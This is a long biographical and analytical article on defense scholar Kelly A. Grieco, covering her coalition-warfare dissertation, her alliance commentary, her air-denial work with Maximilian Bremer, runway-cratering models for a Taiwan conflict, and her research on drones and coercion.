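# Kelly A. Grieco's career and her work on airpower, drones and alliances

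## Education, teaching and policy posts

Kelly A. Grieco is an American political scientist who writes on airpower, military alliances and US defense strategy. She is a senior fellow at the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan research institute in Washington. She is best known for arguing, mostly with the former Air Force colonel Maximilian Bremer, that the United States should plan first to keep an enemy from using the air effectively, and only later try to control the air. This reverses the US Air Force's usual order of priorities. Grieco used to teach Air Force officers, which is part of why they read her work.

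Grieco earned her undergraduate degree in government at Dartmouth College and her doctorate in political science at MIT, where she was an affiliate of the Security Studies Program, according to her Georgetown University faculty profile, *Kelly Grieco*. Her adviser at MIT was Barry Posen, a scholar of military doctrine and a prominent advocate of a more restrained American foreign policy.

### The dissertation on coalition warfare

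*War by coalition*, Grieco's doctoral dissertation, proposes a "realist-institutionalist" theory of why some coalitions fight better than others (Grieco, 2016). It is realist in holding that allies never fully trust each other, because each has to worry that its partner will attack late, or hold back and let someone else take the losses. It is institutionalist in holding that a coalition can manage those fears by the way it organizes itself. In the most effective coalitions, she argued, the members plan the war jointly at both the political and the military level, a single commander with an integrated staff directs the fighting, and information passes freely between the national armies.

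Reserves are an example of why this might matter. An army that doesn't know its ally's plans will keep troops back to protect whatever it cares about most. In the spring of 1918, the British worried about the Channel ports and the French about Paris. Troops that each army holds back for itself aren't available where the coalition as a whole needs them, and it takes a commander with authority over both armies to send them there.

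Grieco tested the theory with a statistical analysis of all interstate coalition wars between 1816 and 2007, using the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list of modern wars. She then drew on primary documents, memoirs and battle accounts to write two detailed histories of France and Britain as allies, one covering 1914-18 and the other May and June 1940, when Germany defeated them in about six weeks. Her main finding is that the design of a coalition's military institutions accounts for differences in battlefield performance, both between coalitions and within one coalition over time.

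The evidence of change over time seems more persuasive than the comparison across coalitions. Allies that already trust each other may both build better joint staffs and fight better, so the comparison could mistake the effect of trust for the effect of the staffs. Britain and France were partners throughout the First World War while their command arrangements changed, which partly addresses that worry. But American troops were also pouring into France in the same months of 1918 that the Allies accepted a common commander. The contrast with 1940 has a similar weakness, since the German way of attacking had changed as well.

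That common commander was the French general Ferdinand Foch. Grieco (2018) wrote about him again in "Fighting and Learning in the Great War", an article on four lessons in coalition warfare in the Autumn issue of Parameters, the US Army War College's quarterly. In an extract that a history website later published, Grieco (2023) quoted the head of the British mission to the French army, who was thankful that a "central authority" was now fighting the battle as a whole. She also quoted a tribute from the enemy side that credited Foch with subordinating the allies' separate interests to a common purpose.

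### Teaching at Air University

Before she moved to Washington's think tanks, Grieco was an assistant professor at the Air Command and Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, most of them majors. When the Atlantic Council (2022) hired her, it wrote that she had also served there as course director for war theory and director of instruction in international security. The college is part of Air University, the Air Force's system of professional schools at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. The Army Air Forces founded Air University in March 1946, more than a year before the Air Force became a separate service. Its commander, writing in Air & Space Power Journal (2026), traces it to the Army's wish to end the prewar split between its doctrinal agencies and to give junior and senior officers a proper sequence of schooling.

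Strategic Studies Quarterly, an Air University journal, published Grieco's article *The 2018 National Defense Strategy* on 28 May 2018. In it, she discussed the Pentagon document that put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, and welcomed the shift as a reason for restraint. In a passage the Atlantic Council later excerpted, she warned against squandering American power on trying to remake other countries' internal affairs by force, and urged Washington to "avoid unnecessary military engagements" while it rebuilt its strength.

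Grieco has stayed involved with those journals since leaving her teaching post. She and Bremer guest-edited the Fall 2024 issue, *Rethinking Airpower in the 21st Century*, of Air University's airpower journal *Æther*, and she sat on the journal's advisory board. The issue was about the air littoral, the airspace below the altitudes where high-end fighters and bombers usually fly. General James Slife, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, wrote the opening essay. In 2026, after staff cuts, Air University Press merged *Æther* and a sister journal into a revived *Air & Space Power Journal*, and Grieco is one of its editorial advisors. The lead article in its first issue, by retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, is a long defense of air superiority that criticizes a paper by Bremer and Grieco, among others.

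### The Atlantic Council and Stimson

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, announced on 4 January 2022 that Grieco was joining its New American Engagement Initiative, which began in 2020, as a senior fellow. Mathew Burrows and Christopher Preble co-directed the initiative. Preble, a historian and former naval officer, had run foreign policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute for years before the Atlantic Council recruited him in June 2020 (Atlantic Council, 2020). In *Engagement Reframed*, Manning and Preble (2022) described the initiative's mission as challenging the assumptions behind US foreign policy and proposing different priorities, moving money and forces to match where necessary.

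She appears to have stayed for less than a year. On 30 August 2022 the Atlantic Council published the paper by Bremer and Grieco that Deptula criticizes. On 14 November the Stimson Center held an event on her subject, "Ukraine and the Future of Air Warfare", although the listing does not name her. She therefore most likely moved in the autumn of 2022, but no announcement gives the exact date.

At Stimson she again works under Preble, who directs the Reimagining US Grand Strategy program. According to the Stimson Center's summary, he has argued that the United States cannot keep the peace everywhere by itself and does not need overwhelming military power in all places at all times to keep Americans safe and prosperous. He argues that it should set priorities, share responsibility with other countries, and rely more on diplomacy, trade and cultural exchange than on force. The program also takes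 a junior researcher from the Koch Associate Program, a career scheme advertised in Stand Together Fellowships' *KAP 2025-2026*. Like Preble's years at Cato, this links the program to the libertarian wing of the restraint movement, but it does not show who pays for Grieco's research.

Grieco is also an adjunct professor in Georgetown University's Center for Security Studies and a nonresident fellow at Marine Corps University's Brute Krulak Center. Her Stimson Center profile, *Kelly A. Grieco*, lists earlier fellowships from the Tobin Project, the Smith Richardson Foundation and MIT's Center for International Studies, and a place in the German Marshall Fund's Young Strategists Forum. In 2024 she won the Christopher Coker Prize for an article she co-wrote on whether armed drones can coerce an opponent.

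### From coalitions to alliances

Her dissertation was about how allies fight together. Much of her commentary continues that subject, but since 2022 she has more often asked which allies will fight at all and how much of the work the United States should do for them.

On 22 March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she and Alec Evans argued in Defense News that President Biden should nudge the Europeans to lead NATO themselves. According to the Atlantic Council, they said a relationship built on American dominance and European military dependence had run its course. That June, she and Marie Jourdain wrote in World Politics Review that "democracy versus autocracy" was the wrong way to frame the war because the slogan had rallied the United States and Europe but failed to persuade much of the rest of the world. When NATO announced that summer that it would assign forces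 in advance to defend particular countries, she told Defense News that the alliance was trying to turn a tripwire into a "brick wall". Having spent years on command arrangements, she also asked whether those forces would have other duties, adding, according to the Atlantic Council, that "the devil is in the details".

Her work on Asia is more sceptical. In "The Elusive Indo-Pacific Coalition", published in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2024, she and the defense analyst Jennifer Kavanagh argued that island states have less reason to join a common defense than neighbors on land do. On land, the invasion of one state immediately threatens the next, which gives neighbors a strong reason to band together, and NATO grew out of that. Oceans act as barriers, so an attack on one island state leaves the others fairly safe for the time being. In an op-ed from about the same time, "Why NATO Should Stay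 Out of Asia", she argued that the alliance is not equipped for Asian contingencies, according to the Stimson Center's summary.

A later survey, *Fit for Purpose* by Preble, Grieco and Ashford, gives the geographic argument some support. They surveyed foreign policy specialists in 24 allied countries plus Israel and Taiwan in April and July 2025, and also conducted interviews in the Middle East, Europe and East Asia. In the Indo-Pacific, 71% of respondents named China as a near-term threat and 3% named Russia, while in Europe about 59% named Russia and 4% named China. Only 11% of the Indo-Pacific respondents expected their country to contribute to regional military operations if a war came. Most chose logistics, economic measures or bases for nonlethal purposes. Across all regions, 19% expected their country to take part in direct combat.

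The respondents were mainly academics and think-tank staff whom the researchers found by referral, and the researchers warn that the sample is not fully representative. A specialist's guess in peacetime is also not a good measure of what a government would do with missiles landing nearby. But the pattern fits the interviews. Officials in Manila said that American access to Philippine bases in a war over Taiwan was far from assured, and officials in Tokyo cautioned against expecting Japan to take a direct combat role.

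Preble and colleagues conclude that Washington should treat alliances as flexible and often temporary, and look for partnerships on particular issues that don't automatically carry a security guarantee. They suggest that Indo-Pacific alliances may be healthier than NATO, because allies who fear both abandonment and being dragged into a war have more reason to share the burden. This is in tension with Grieco's dissertation, which found that the coalitions with the deepest joint institutions fought best. The two positions can be reconciled, since the dissertation is about how to win a war alongside allies and the later work is about which wars to promise to fight. But integrated staffs and common plans take years to build. Britain and France did not get a common commander until the fourth year of the First World War. If the United States assembles its coalitions case by case, it will have fewer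 commitments, but Grieco's earlier evidence suggests it will also fight less well beside its partners, a drawback that Preble and colleagues do not address.

### Maximilian Bremer and Atropos Group

Bremer has been Grieco's main co-author on airpower since their 2021 article in *Parameters*, in which, according to the editor of *Æther*, they coined the term "air littoral". He was a serving colonel when they wrote for War on the Rocks in June 2022 and when they edited *Æther* in 2024, but has since retired. Lawfare's contributor page for Maximilian K. Bremer describes him as a nonresident fellow in Grieco's program at Stimson and head of mission engineering and strategy for Atropos Group.

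Atropos, founded in 2025, develops uncrewed aircraft. Its first design, the Tacit Spear, is a twin-engine cargo plane meant to fly autonomously, carry about 20,000 pounds and use rough airfields as short as 5,000 feet. An Aviation Week story, available in full as UAS Vision's *Startup Aims to Deliver Autonomous Airlifter for USAF By 2028*, reported early funding of $6 million and a development cost in the billions. The founders planned to raise about four fifths of the total privately and then offer the aircraft to the Pentagon as a service. They planned to carry cargo first, but the hold could also carry munitions, including mines. Atropos also advertised for a *Chief Weapons & Mission Systems Integration Engineer* to fit air-launched weapons to its aircraft.

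CHAOS Industries, which makes radars and other equipment for finding and stopping drones, bought Atropos Group in July 2026. Axios' *Chaos Industries scoops up Atropos Group* (2026) broke the news on July 29. CHAOS said the Atropos team would join it and the combined firm would build a mobile system to detect, track and defeat drones and other threats. Its announcement lists new posts for Atropos' two founders, Vince Dutcavich and Colin Carroll, but does not mention Bremer, so his title may be out of date.

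This job is relevant to the pair's recent work because Bremer and Grieco argue that the Air Force should take cheap uncrewed aircraft, and defenses against them, much more seriously, and Bremer's employer sells or hopes to sell both. However, the core of their argument predates the company by at least three years, and the company's prospects don't depend on the Air Force accepting air denial. Aviation Week traced the need for an aircraft like the Tacit Spear to a 2024 wargame at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, whose dean, Deptula, defends air superiority. The players wanted to base uncrewed combat jets on small airstrips near Taiwan but had no safe way to resupply them.

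### Where she publishes

Grieco has published research articles in academic and military journals, including *International Politics* on drones and coercion, *The Washington Quarterly* on Indo-Pacific alliances, and *Parameters*, *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and *Æther* on coalition history, defense strategy and airpower. She and Bremer made the case for air denial to a wider military readership in War on the Rocks, a website on strategy and defense. In a June 2022 article there, noted by the Atlantic Council, they argued that Ukraine's success in contesting its skies should worry Western air forces. Grieco has also written shorter opinion pieces for Defense News, including one on NATO timed for that week's summits in Brussels, and a January 2022 article for The Diplomat that called the US-China space race a myth. She and Bremer both contribute to Lawfare, a site on national security law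 and policy. Her Stimson profile also lists Breaking Defense and Foreign Affairs among the outlets for her work.

Grieco writes policy briefs and quick commentary for the Stimson Center. In a recent brief, she and Hunter Slingbaum warn that Chinese missiles and artillery could ground Taiwan's F-16 fighters for weeks. She also contributed to a recent group commentary on the US-Israeli strikes on Iran.

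## The case for denying the air before trying to control it

In American military doctrine, control of the air is a scale that runs from no control to parity, then air superiority, then air supremacy. Air superiority means having enough control, at a given time and place, to operate without prohibitive interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. A force with air superiority can still lose aircraft, as long as the losses don't stop it from carrying out its mission. Air supremacy means the enemy cannot interfere effectively.

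Air denial means keeping an enemy air force from operating effectively without controlling the airspace oneself. A side that succeeds at it may hardly be able to fly over the battlefield, and two enemies can deny each other the air at the same time. Grieco and Bremer think denial is often all the United States needs at the start of a war, because in Europe and Asia it wants to stop other countries from seizing territory, and an invader needs the air more than a defender does. They built this argument in stages, starting with the lowest part of the sky.

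### The air littoral

In *The Air Littoral*, Bremer and Grieco (2021) adapted the naval term "littoral", the coastal zone where forces on land and at sea can reach each other. The air littoral, generally below 10,000 feet, runs from the earth's surface to the "coordinating altitude", which commanders set to separate low-flying users of the airspace from the aircraft above. Forces can contest it from the air or the ground.

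Doctrine already treated air control as limited by time and area, and Bremer and Grieco added altitude. An air force might control the sky over a city above 15,000 feet for an afternoon, but not at 500 feet. For most of the last century this hardly mattered, because whoever won the medium and high altitudes, which Bremer and Grieco call the "blue skies", also got enough control of the air below.

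In *Contesting the Air Littoral*, Grieco and Bremer used examples from two wars to show that this control was never complete. On the tenth day of the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf proclaimed air supremacy over Iraq, whose air force had stopped flying fixed-wing aircraft. But Iraqi antiaircraft guns and short-range heat-seeking missiles kept firing, and over the whole war they accounted for 71% of the coalition's aircraft losses. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the commander of US air forces in Europe said allied planes could go anywhere at any time, but this was strictly true only above 15,000 feet.

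In both of those wars the Western air forces could avoid most of the danger by staying high, and they won. Mosul, the Iraqi city that the Islamic State held until 2017, is better evidence for the argument. American aircraft had supremacy in the blue skies there, yet Islamic State fighters flew small quadcopters loaded with explosives beneath them, killed or wounded dozens of Iraqi soldiers, and nearly halted the Iraqi offensive. The head of US special operations forces said the drones were "right overhead and underneath our air superiority". The Islamic State was using the low air to attack, whereas enemies in the earlier wars had only shot at aircraft that flew into it. Mosul shows that control of the blue skies no longer secures the air below. Iraqi troops still took the city eventually, so an army without control of the air below does not necessarily lose.

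Grieco and Bremer also argue that drones weaken an old limit on airpower. Aircraft have to land, so an air force could not stay over an area continuously. During the race for Tunis in November 1942, the Allies flew nearly twice as many sorties as the Germans, but their airfields were so distant that their aircraft could rarely spend more than ten minutes over the battlefield. German dive bombers waited at nearby bases until the Allied aircraft left. Small drones must land too, but they are cheap enough that an army can always keep some overhead by sending replacements.

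Fast jets are poorly suited to clearing out drones because they turn in wide arcs, and at low altitude their pilots see less and have little time to react. Bremer and Grieco added that the Air Force's 72-hour planning cycle is too slow for this kind of fight, and that an enemy who can 3D-print drones as fast as he loses them won't weaken the way Cold War planners expected. They proposed giving lower-level commanders more authority and aiming to create temporary protective bubbles around troops and aircraft at critical moments.

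### Corbett and Ukraine

The 2021 article described a threat to American air control. A year later, Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Bremer and Grieco to see the same conditions as an opportunity for the defender. They set out the idea in *In Denial About Denial* (2022), which the website Le Rubicon published in French as *Dans le déni sur le déni*.

Early airpower theorists such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet wanted command of the air, meaning the ability to fly while stopping the enemy from flying. Bremer and Grieco traced this to a popular reading of the American naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan, in which a navy's task is to find the enemy fleet and destroy it in a decisive battle. They preferred Mahan's British contemporary Julian Corbett, who thought total command of the sea was impracticable because no navy can be everywhere. In Corbett's view, command is normally in dispute.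 A strong navy can settle for control of a limited area for a limited time, and a weaker one can still deny the enemy the use of the sea by keeping a "fleet in being". Such a fleet avoids decisive battle but stays mobile and threatening, so the enemy must always guard against it.

Ukraine's air defenses worked like such a fleet. The country began the war with 250 launchers for the S-300, a long-range surface-to-air missile. Eleven weeks later, the open-source site Oryx had confirmed the loss of only 24 from photographs and video, and listed 96 destroyed Russian aircraft. Bremer and Grieco warned against reading too much into these numbers, because Ukraine carefully controlled information about its losses. They put more weight on how the Russians behaved. A senior Pentagon official observed that Russian pilots were reluctant to enter Ukrainian airspace and did not stay long when they did.

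Some pilots tried flying low to avoid Ukrainian radar, but that brought them within range of antiaircraft guns and thousands of shoulder-fired missiles, including about 1,400 American Stingers (Bremer and Grieco, *Air denial*, 2022). When the fighting moved to the Donbas, Russia brought in more air defenses of its own, after which neither side could use crewed aircraft consistently near the front. Many Western analysts blamed Russian incompetence, an explanation that Bremer and Grieco called comforting but mistaken.

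Denial also helped Ukraine attack. In *Success denied*, published in Defense News, Grieco and Bremer argued that Russia's crewed aircraft, kept at a distance, could not locate Ukrainian forces as they gathered or respond quickly when Ukraine counterattacked in 2022.

### How the layers work

Bremer and Grieco (2023) used these observations in *In Defense of Denial* to design "volumetric defense", meaning defense in depth across both distance and altitude.

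An attacker flying high would first meet the outer layer, which combines sensors, fighters with air-to-air missiles, jamming, cyberattacks, and vehicle-mounted long- and medium-range surface-to-air missiles. The attacker could dive to hide from distant radars, but would then fly into the inner layer of thousands of antiaircraft guns, short-range and shoulder-fired missiles, rockets and drones. Like the barrage balloons of the world wars, some of the drones would block parts of the low air and force aircraft into narrow corridors that guns and missiles cover. Even a near miss might damage an aircraft enough to end its mission. If the attacker stayed out of the low air altogether, the drones there would be free to watch and strike the troops or ships below.

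The layers support one another but do not depend on one another completely. Destroying the long-range missiles would open the blue skies but would not clear the air littoral. Bremer and Grieco regard ground-based missiles and guns as the foundation of air denial and small drones as an addition. They stressed this after Caitlin Lee, in War on the Rocks, interpreted their proposal as a defense based mainly on cheap quadcopters.

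All of this depends on the launchers surviving. A crew can fire, switch off its radar, drive away and hide among trees or buildings, while the aircraft looking for it has to cross open sky. If the aircraft stays at a safe distance, the crew has more time to move. Bremer and Grieco often cite the hunt for Iraq's truck-mounted Scud missiles in 1991, when the American-led coalition had air superiority and still could not confirm that it had destroyed a single launcher from the air. The comparison is imperfect. Scud crews could not shoot at the aircraft hunting them, which made the search easier than it would be against air defenses. But they also did not need radar to fire, whereas many surface-to-air missile batteries do, and using it can give away their position. A battery that stays silent to survive isn't shooting anything down, but by Corbett's logic it may still help deny the air as long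 as enemy pilots believe it could fire at any moment.

### A Chinese landing on Taiwan

Grieco and Bremer apply this argument mainly to Taiwan. To invade, China would have to carry an army across the Taiwan Strait in ships and protect it with aircraft. According to Chinese military writings, such an operation is unlikely to work without air superiority. Bremer and Grieco cite a historical study in which modern amphibious operations succeeded only 14% of the time without it. That figure probably overstates the importance of air superiority, since a side that lacks it is often weaker in other ways.

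Their model is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led the Royal Air Force's fighters, needed to keep enough of them flying until autumn weather made a German crossing too risky. He could do that without destroying the German air force. When Hitler postponed the invasion that September, he gave the survival of the British fighter force as his main reason. The Royal Navy was also an obstacle to invasion, but the case still shows a defender succeeding without control of the air.

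Over the Taiwan Strait, large numbers of drones would look for invasion ships and report their positions to the aircraft, submarines and warships able to sink them. The drones could also relay radio messages if China jammed American satellites. Chinese commanders would have to choose between using up antiaircraft missiles on cheap drones and leaving the drones overhead. Grieco and Bremer concede that one small drone is unlikely to sink or even damage a ship, but many attacking together from different directions might disable a ship's sensors and communications.

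They think the attacker has the tactical advantage in the low air, because small drones are hard to stop. That helps the side on the strategic defensive, since an invader has to leave cover and advance while the defender can hide and wait.

### How long missiles could close the runways

A plan that begins with air superiority requires American aircraft to be able to take off. To test whether they could, Grieco, Hunter Slingbaum and Jonathan Walker modeled repeated Chinese missile attacks on the runways that American forces would use in Japan, Guam and other Pacific islands in the Stimson Center's *Cratering Effects* (2024).

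A fighter needs an undamaged strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide. A tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight, needs one 7,000 feet long and 147 feet wide. At Marine Corps Air Station Futenma in Okinawa, one band of craters across the middle of the 9,000-foot runway and another across the parallel taxiway would leave no strip long enough for fighters. Cratering the runway alone would stop tankers, because the taxiway is too narrow for them. China can therefore ground tankers with fewer missiles per attack, which lets it keep them grounded for longer.

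In the simulation, China attacks all the bases at almost the same time, firing the fewest missiles that give at least a 90% chance of closing each one. American crews reopen each runway after eight hours, and China immediately hits it again. This continues until China runs out of missiles that can reach the remaining targets or the closure passes 2,000 hours. The baseline assumes that 95% of Chinese missiles work, that each interceptor has a 60% chance of stopping one, and that China always knows which runways are open. It also assumes that Japan is the only other country in the region to let American forces fight from its bases.

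The model used random draws for uncertainties such as where the small bombs released by each missile would land. These are the shortest closure times it produced, in hours:

| Scenario | Japan, fighters | Japan, tankers | Guam and other islands, fighters | Guam and other islands, tankers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US bases only | 280 | 800 | 40 | 96 |
| Adding Japanese military bases and civilian airfields on the Pacific islands | 88 | 232 | 32 | 88 |
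| Also adding civilian airfields in Japan | 72 | 216 | 32 | 88 |
| Dispersal, faster repairs and more missile defense | 24 | 64 | 24 | 64 |

In the baseline, American bases in Japan were closed to fighters for nearly 12 days and to tankers for more than 33. The tanker figure matters more because fighters flying from Okinawa could barely reach the Taiwan Strait and return without refueling, and those based farther away could not.

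When Grieco, Slingbaum and Walker assumed that Chinese missiles were less reliable and less accurate, the closures fell by up to 40%. Better interception made little difference. Even with each interceptor's chance of success raised to 80%, fighters in Japan were grounded for 256 hours, because the defenders ran out of interceptors within the first day. Two members of an Air Force analysis division reviewed the code, according to the acknowledgements.

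Some assumptions favor China, especially its perfect knowledge of the damage. China would also have to keep firing missiles at runways when its commanders wanted them for ships, ports and headquarters. Other assumptions favor the United States. Eight-hour repairs require crews, equipment and quick-setting concrete to be in place already, and the Stimson Center team calculated that about eight missile hits could use up a base's repair material. The hours in the table are best used to compare policies. By that comparison, spreading aircraft across Japanese military bases helps a great deal, while adding Japan's civilian airfields gains only 16 more hours.

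Other researchers agree about the danger but not always about the remedy. Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense* that base defenses have not kept up with the missile threat. Vogel (2026) calls for stronger base defenses in *Winning at Sea by Controlling the Air*. According to FlightGlobal, Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press estimated that 300 hardened shelters, together with missile defense and dispersal to 24 bases, could limit losses to 52 of 450 aircraft. These findings are compatible with Grieco's because shelters protect aircraft but don't reopen runways.

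Her team recommended faster runway repair and more use of Japanese military bases, but they did not think any amount of spending would make the bases safe again. They wanted the Air Force to station large numbers of cheap, runway-independent aircraft near the fighting, with bombers in a secondary role, and wanted allies to do most of the early work of contesting the air. Grieco doubts that many Asian countries would join a war over Taiwan, but under this plan they would mostly defend their own skies, which she expects island states to do.

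The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap*, the 2026 brief on Taiwan's own air force, used an adapted version of the model. It assumed each repair would take Taiwan 24 hours. Older Chinese short-range missiles alone could then close Taiwan's six main fighter bases for more than two weeks, and adding long-range rocket artillery extended the closure to nearly a month. With every countermeasure combined, the shortest closure was still 56 hours. The brief urges Taiwan to reconsider its purchase of new F-16s and buy mobile missiles and drones instead.

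### Denial first, superiority later

If American aircraft may be stuck on the ground or far away in the first weeks, it makes sense to postpone the contest for air superiority. In *The Future of Airpower Is Denial*, Grieco and Bremer (2025) called their version of this approach "culmination-based air control". In military theory, an attack culminates when the attacker has spent too much strength to continue successfully.

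In the first phase, mobile missiles, guns, drones and a limited number of advanced aircraft keep the air contested. Grieco and Bremer compare these forces to an "ablative layer", a coating that wears away while protecting what is underneath, because they absorb China's opening attacks and use up its munitions. In the second phase, once gaps appear, fighters and bombers open short windows of air superiority. In the third, they widen those windows into sustained control. Political leaders could also stop along the way to hold a defensive position or negotiate.

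The first of their three reasons for this order is deterrence. Beijing can reasonably doubt that an American plan will work if it depends on gaining air superiority near China. Under a denial plan, China's leaders have to ask whether they can control the air above their own invasion force, which is harder.

The second is the risk of nuclear escalation. Surface-to-air missiles on China's coast can reach aircraft over Taiwan, so trying to win air superiority early would create pressure to bomb the mainland, while denial can begin without such strikes. China may run its nuclear and conventional forces through some of the same command networks, so its leaders could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear forces.

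The third reason is cost. The Air Force's planned F-47 fighters cost roughly $300 million each, so the service will be able to buy relatively few and will find it hard to replace any it loses. Cheaper weapons in large numbers could also make China spend more on attacking than the United States spends on defending.

The argument about escalation is weaker for the later phases. Sustained control of the air over Taiwan would presumably still require dealing with the missiles on China's coast, so the plan postpones the decision about whether to attack them and might not avoid it. Grieco and Bremer reply in part that denial puts the burden of escalation on Beijing, which would have to strike American or allied bases to win control of the air. But in Grieco's runway study, China strikes such bases at the start of the war. An American president would then be under pressure to hit launchers on the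 mainland from the first day, even if the Air Force was only trying to deny China control of the air.

Timing is another problem because Grieco and Bremer do not say how a commander would know that China had culminated. A commander could roughly judge this by comparing the number of missiles China had fired with estimates of its stockpile. If the estimate was too low or China had held some missiles back, the fighters and tankers that returned to reopened runways would be exposed to the next attack.

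## What she says about drones, automation and AI

Grieco's plans for air denial rely heavily on drones, but she has also written about their weakness as a tool of coercion. In June 2021, a few months before the article on the air littoral appeared, she and the political scientist J. Wesley Hutto published "Can Drones Coerce?" in *International Politics*. The article examines whether armed drones can make terrorist groups change their behavior, and it won her the Christopher Coker Prize.

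### Drones and coercion

Coercion means using threats or limited force to change an opponent's behavior. Killing a group's members until it can't operate isn't coercion, because nobody in the group has to decide to stop. To coerce a group, a government has to make the consequences of defiance too severe, make clear what it wants, and convince the group that it will carry out its threats. It also has to convince the group that complying will end the attacks, which scholars call assurance.

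Grieco and Hutto concluded that armed drones are poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism. Drones are very good at inflicting harm, because they can watch a place for a long time and kill the people they find there with no pilot at risk. But the same features "complicate the tasks of signaling clear and credible threats and assurances of restraint", according to an extract in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021).

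Drones can weaken assurance because a militant commander who gives up attacks may still hear one overhead, and he can't tell from the sound whether he is safe. Their effect on credibility is less clear. A strike that puts none of the government's own people at risk is a weak sign that the government would do anything harder if the group held out. But such strikes are also easy to repeat, so a threat just to continue them ought to be believable.

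Some of the difficulty may come more from American policy than from the aircraft. A group that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to comply, whether the attacks come from drones or crewed jets. In *Can Drones Coerce?*, a book-chapter version of the article, Grieco and Hutto (2026) call for more transparency and a sharper communication strategy in US counterterrorism, changes that would not require different drones.

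Other research has found more favorable results for drones, but on a different question. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied the eighteen countries that had armed drones, using data from 2001 to 2019. One of their methods compares terrorism within each country over time while accounting for trends common to all of them. They found that armed drone programs were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. This is compatible with Grieco and Hutto's argument, because a group whose bomb makers have been killed may carry out fewer attacks even if the survivors are as defiant as before.

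Grieco returned to coercion in February 2026, as the United States gathered forces for possible strikes on Iran. In *The US Air Force needs more airpower* (2026), she and Bremer drew on the strategist Thomas Schelling to argue that an opponent gives way because it believes the pain will continue. One night of B-2 bomber strikes in June 2025 had damaged facilities that took Iran years to build, yet months later Washington was assembling its largest force in the region since 2003. Grieco and Bremer wanted lasting pressure, which requires large numbers of cheaper aircraft. Her article with Hutto implies that Tehran would also have to believe the pressure would stop if it complied. She and Bremer did not discuss how to provide that assurance, which could be harder with drones constantly overhead.

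### Cheap technology and mass

Grieco's case for drones in a war between states is mostly about having large numbers of them. In their 2024 *Æther* article, Grieco and Bremer explained why so many countries and armed groups can now fight in the air. Governments paid for earlier breakthroughs such as stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs, and could keep them secret because they had few commercial uses. The United States held its lead in both for nearly three decades. Robotics, AI and 3D printing now come mostly from the commercial sector, so they spread much faster. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen, buy off-the-shelf engines and electronics through middlemen and print other parts for drones of their own design.

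A large fleet also lets an air force keep aircraft over an area by rotating them, but there are rarely enough crewed aircraft to do this. When the war with Iran began, the Air Force had 16 E-3s, the large radar planes that direct other aircraft. Bremer and Grieco (2026) write in *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* that the six it deployed were barely enough to keep two patrols going around the clock. After losing one, the Air Force had to either overwork the rest or cut other missions. An air force with hundreds of cheap drones can lose some every day and keep operating.

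China, however, makes far more drones than the United States. Grieco and Bremer wrote in 2024 that the contest for control of the air increasingly favors the side with more cheap aircraft and munitions. In their 2025 New York Times essay, *Reimagining the American War Machine*, they cited estimates that American companies made 5,000 to 6,000 small drones a month and Chinese companies more than 100,000. Miller, Bresnick and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, that lower-cost dual-use models, many of them Chinese, dominate the global commercial market. The technology that helps the Houthis against the US Navy could therefore help China even more.

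Grieco and Bremer answer that crowded low skies favor the defender. Their argument depends on the defender being able to hide, but in April 2026 they wrote that cheap surveillance drones, commercial satellites and social media were making it increasingly difficult to conceal valuable equipment. They had mainly tankers and radar planes in mind, which are much bigger than a truck carrying missiles. But air denial over Taiwan requires such trucks to survive, and China could send a great many drones to look for them.

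### The cost of stopping a Shahed

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. In their 2024 article, Grieco and Bremer pointed out that US Navy ships were firing $2.1 million missiles at Houthi drones that cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

The same problem came up on a larger scale in the war with Iran. In March 2026, NPR's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (Neuman and Lonsdorf, 2026) put the cost of a Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that destroys itself on its target, at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. The interceptor missiles that American Patriot and THAAD defense systems fire at incoming weapons cost millions of dollars each. The article cited Grieco's point that this gap had let Iran drive up the cost of the war for the United States.

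If an interceptor costs $2 million and a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, firing one interceptor at each drone costs 40 to 100 times as much as the drone. Firing two to be safe doubles that ratio. By March 16 the United Arab Emirates had engaged 1,627 drones, according to its defense ministry. If all of them were Shaheds, they cost Iran between $33 million and $81 million, and using one $2 million interceptor on each would have cost about $3.3 billion.

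The actual cost was presumably lower, because fighter jets and cheaper weapons also shoot down drones. After Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which the defenders shot down about 300 drones and missiles, Grieco and Bremer cited a report that the defense had cost at least ten times as much as the attack. They thought this estimate might be too low, because it may have left out fuel, maintenance and other support for the fighters.

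An interceptor can be worth firing even if it costs 100 times as much as the drone, because that ratio leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. If a drone has a one in ten chance of destroying a $300 million fighter, letting it through costs $30 million on average, far more than a $2 million missile. Shooting it down may also save lives. In the first days of the war, an Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations center in Kuwait.

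Scarcity is a more serious problem than cost for a country as rich as the United States, which can run out of interceptors long before it runs out of money. Interceptors are hard to manufacture, and American officials told NPR early in the war that they were worried about running short. A Patriot missile fired at a Shahed is no longer available the next night to stop a ballistic missile, which a machine gun can't do.

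Ukraine has found cheaper ways to stop Shaheds, including jamming, truck-mounted machine guns and, most recently, small interceptor drones such as the Sting. It claims to bring down about 90% of them. President Trump turned down a Ukrainian offer of help in March 2026, saying "We don't need their help in drone defense". Other cheap interceptors were already in development. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) shows one from Merops, an AI-powered anti-drone system, at a NATO demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

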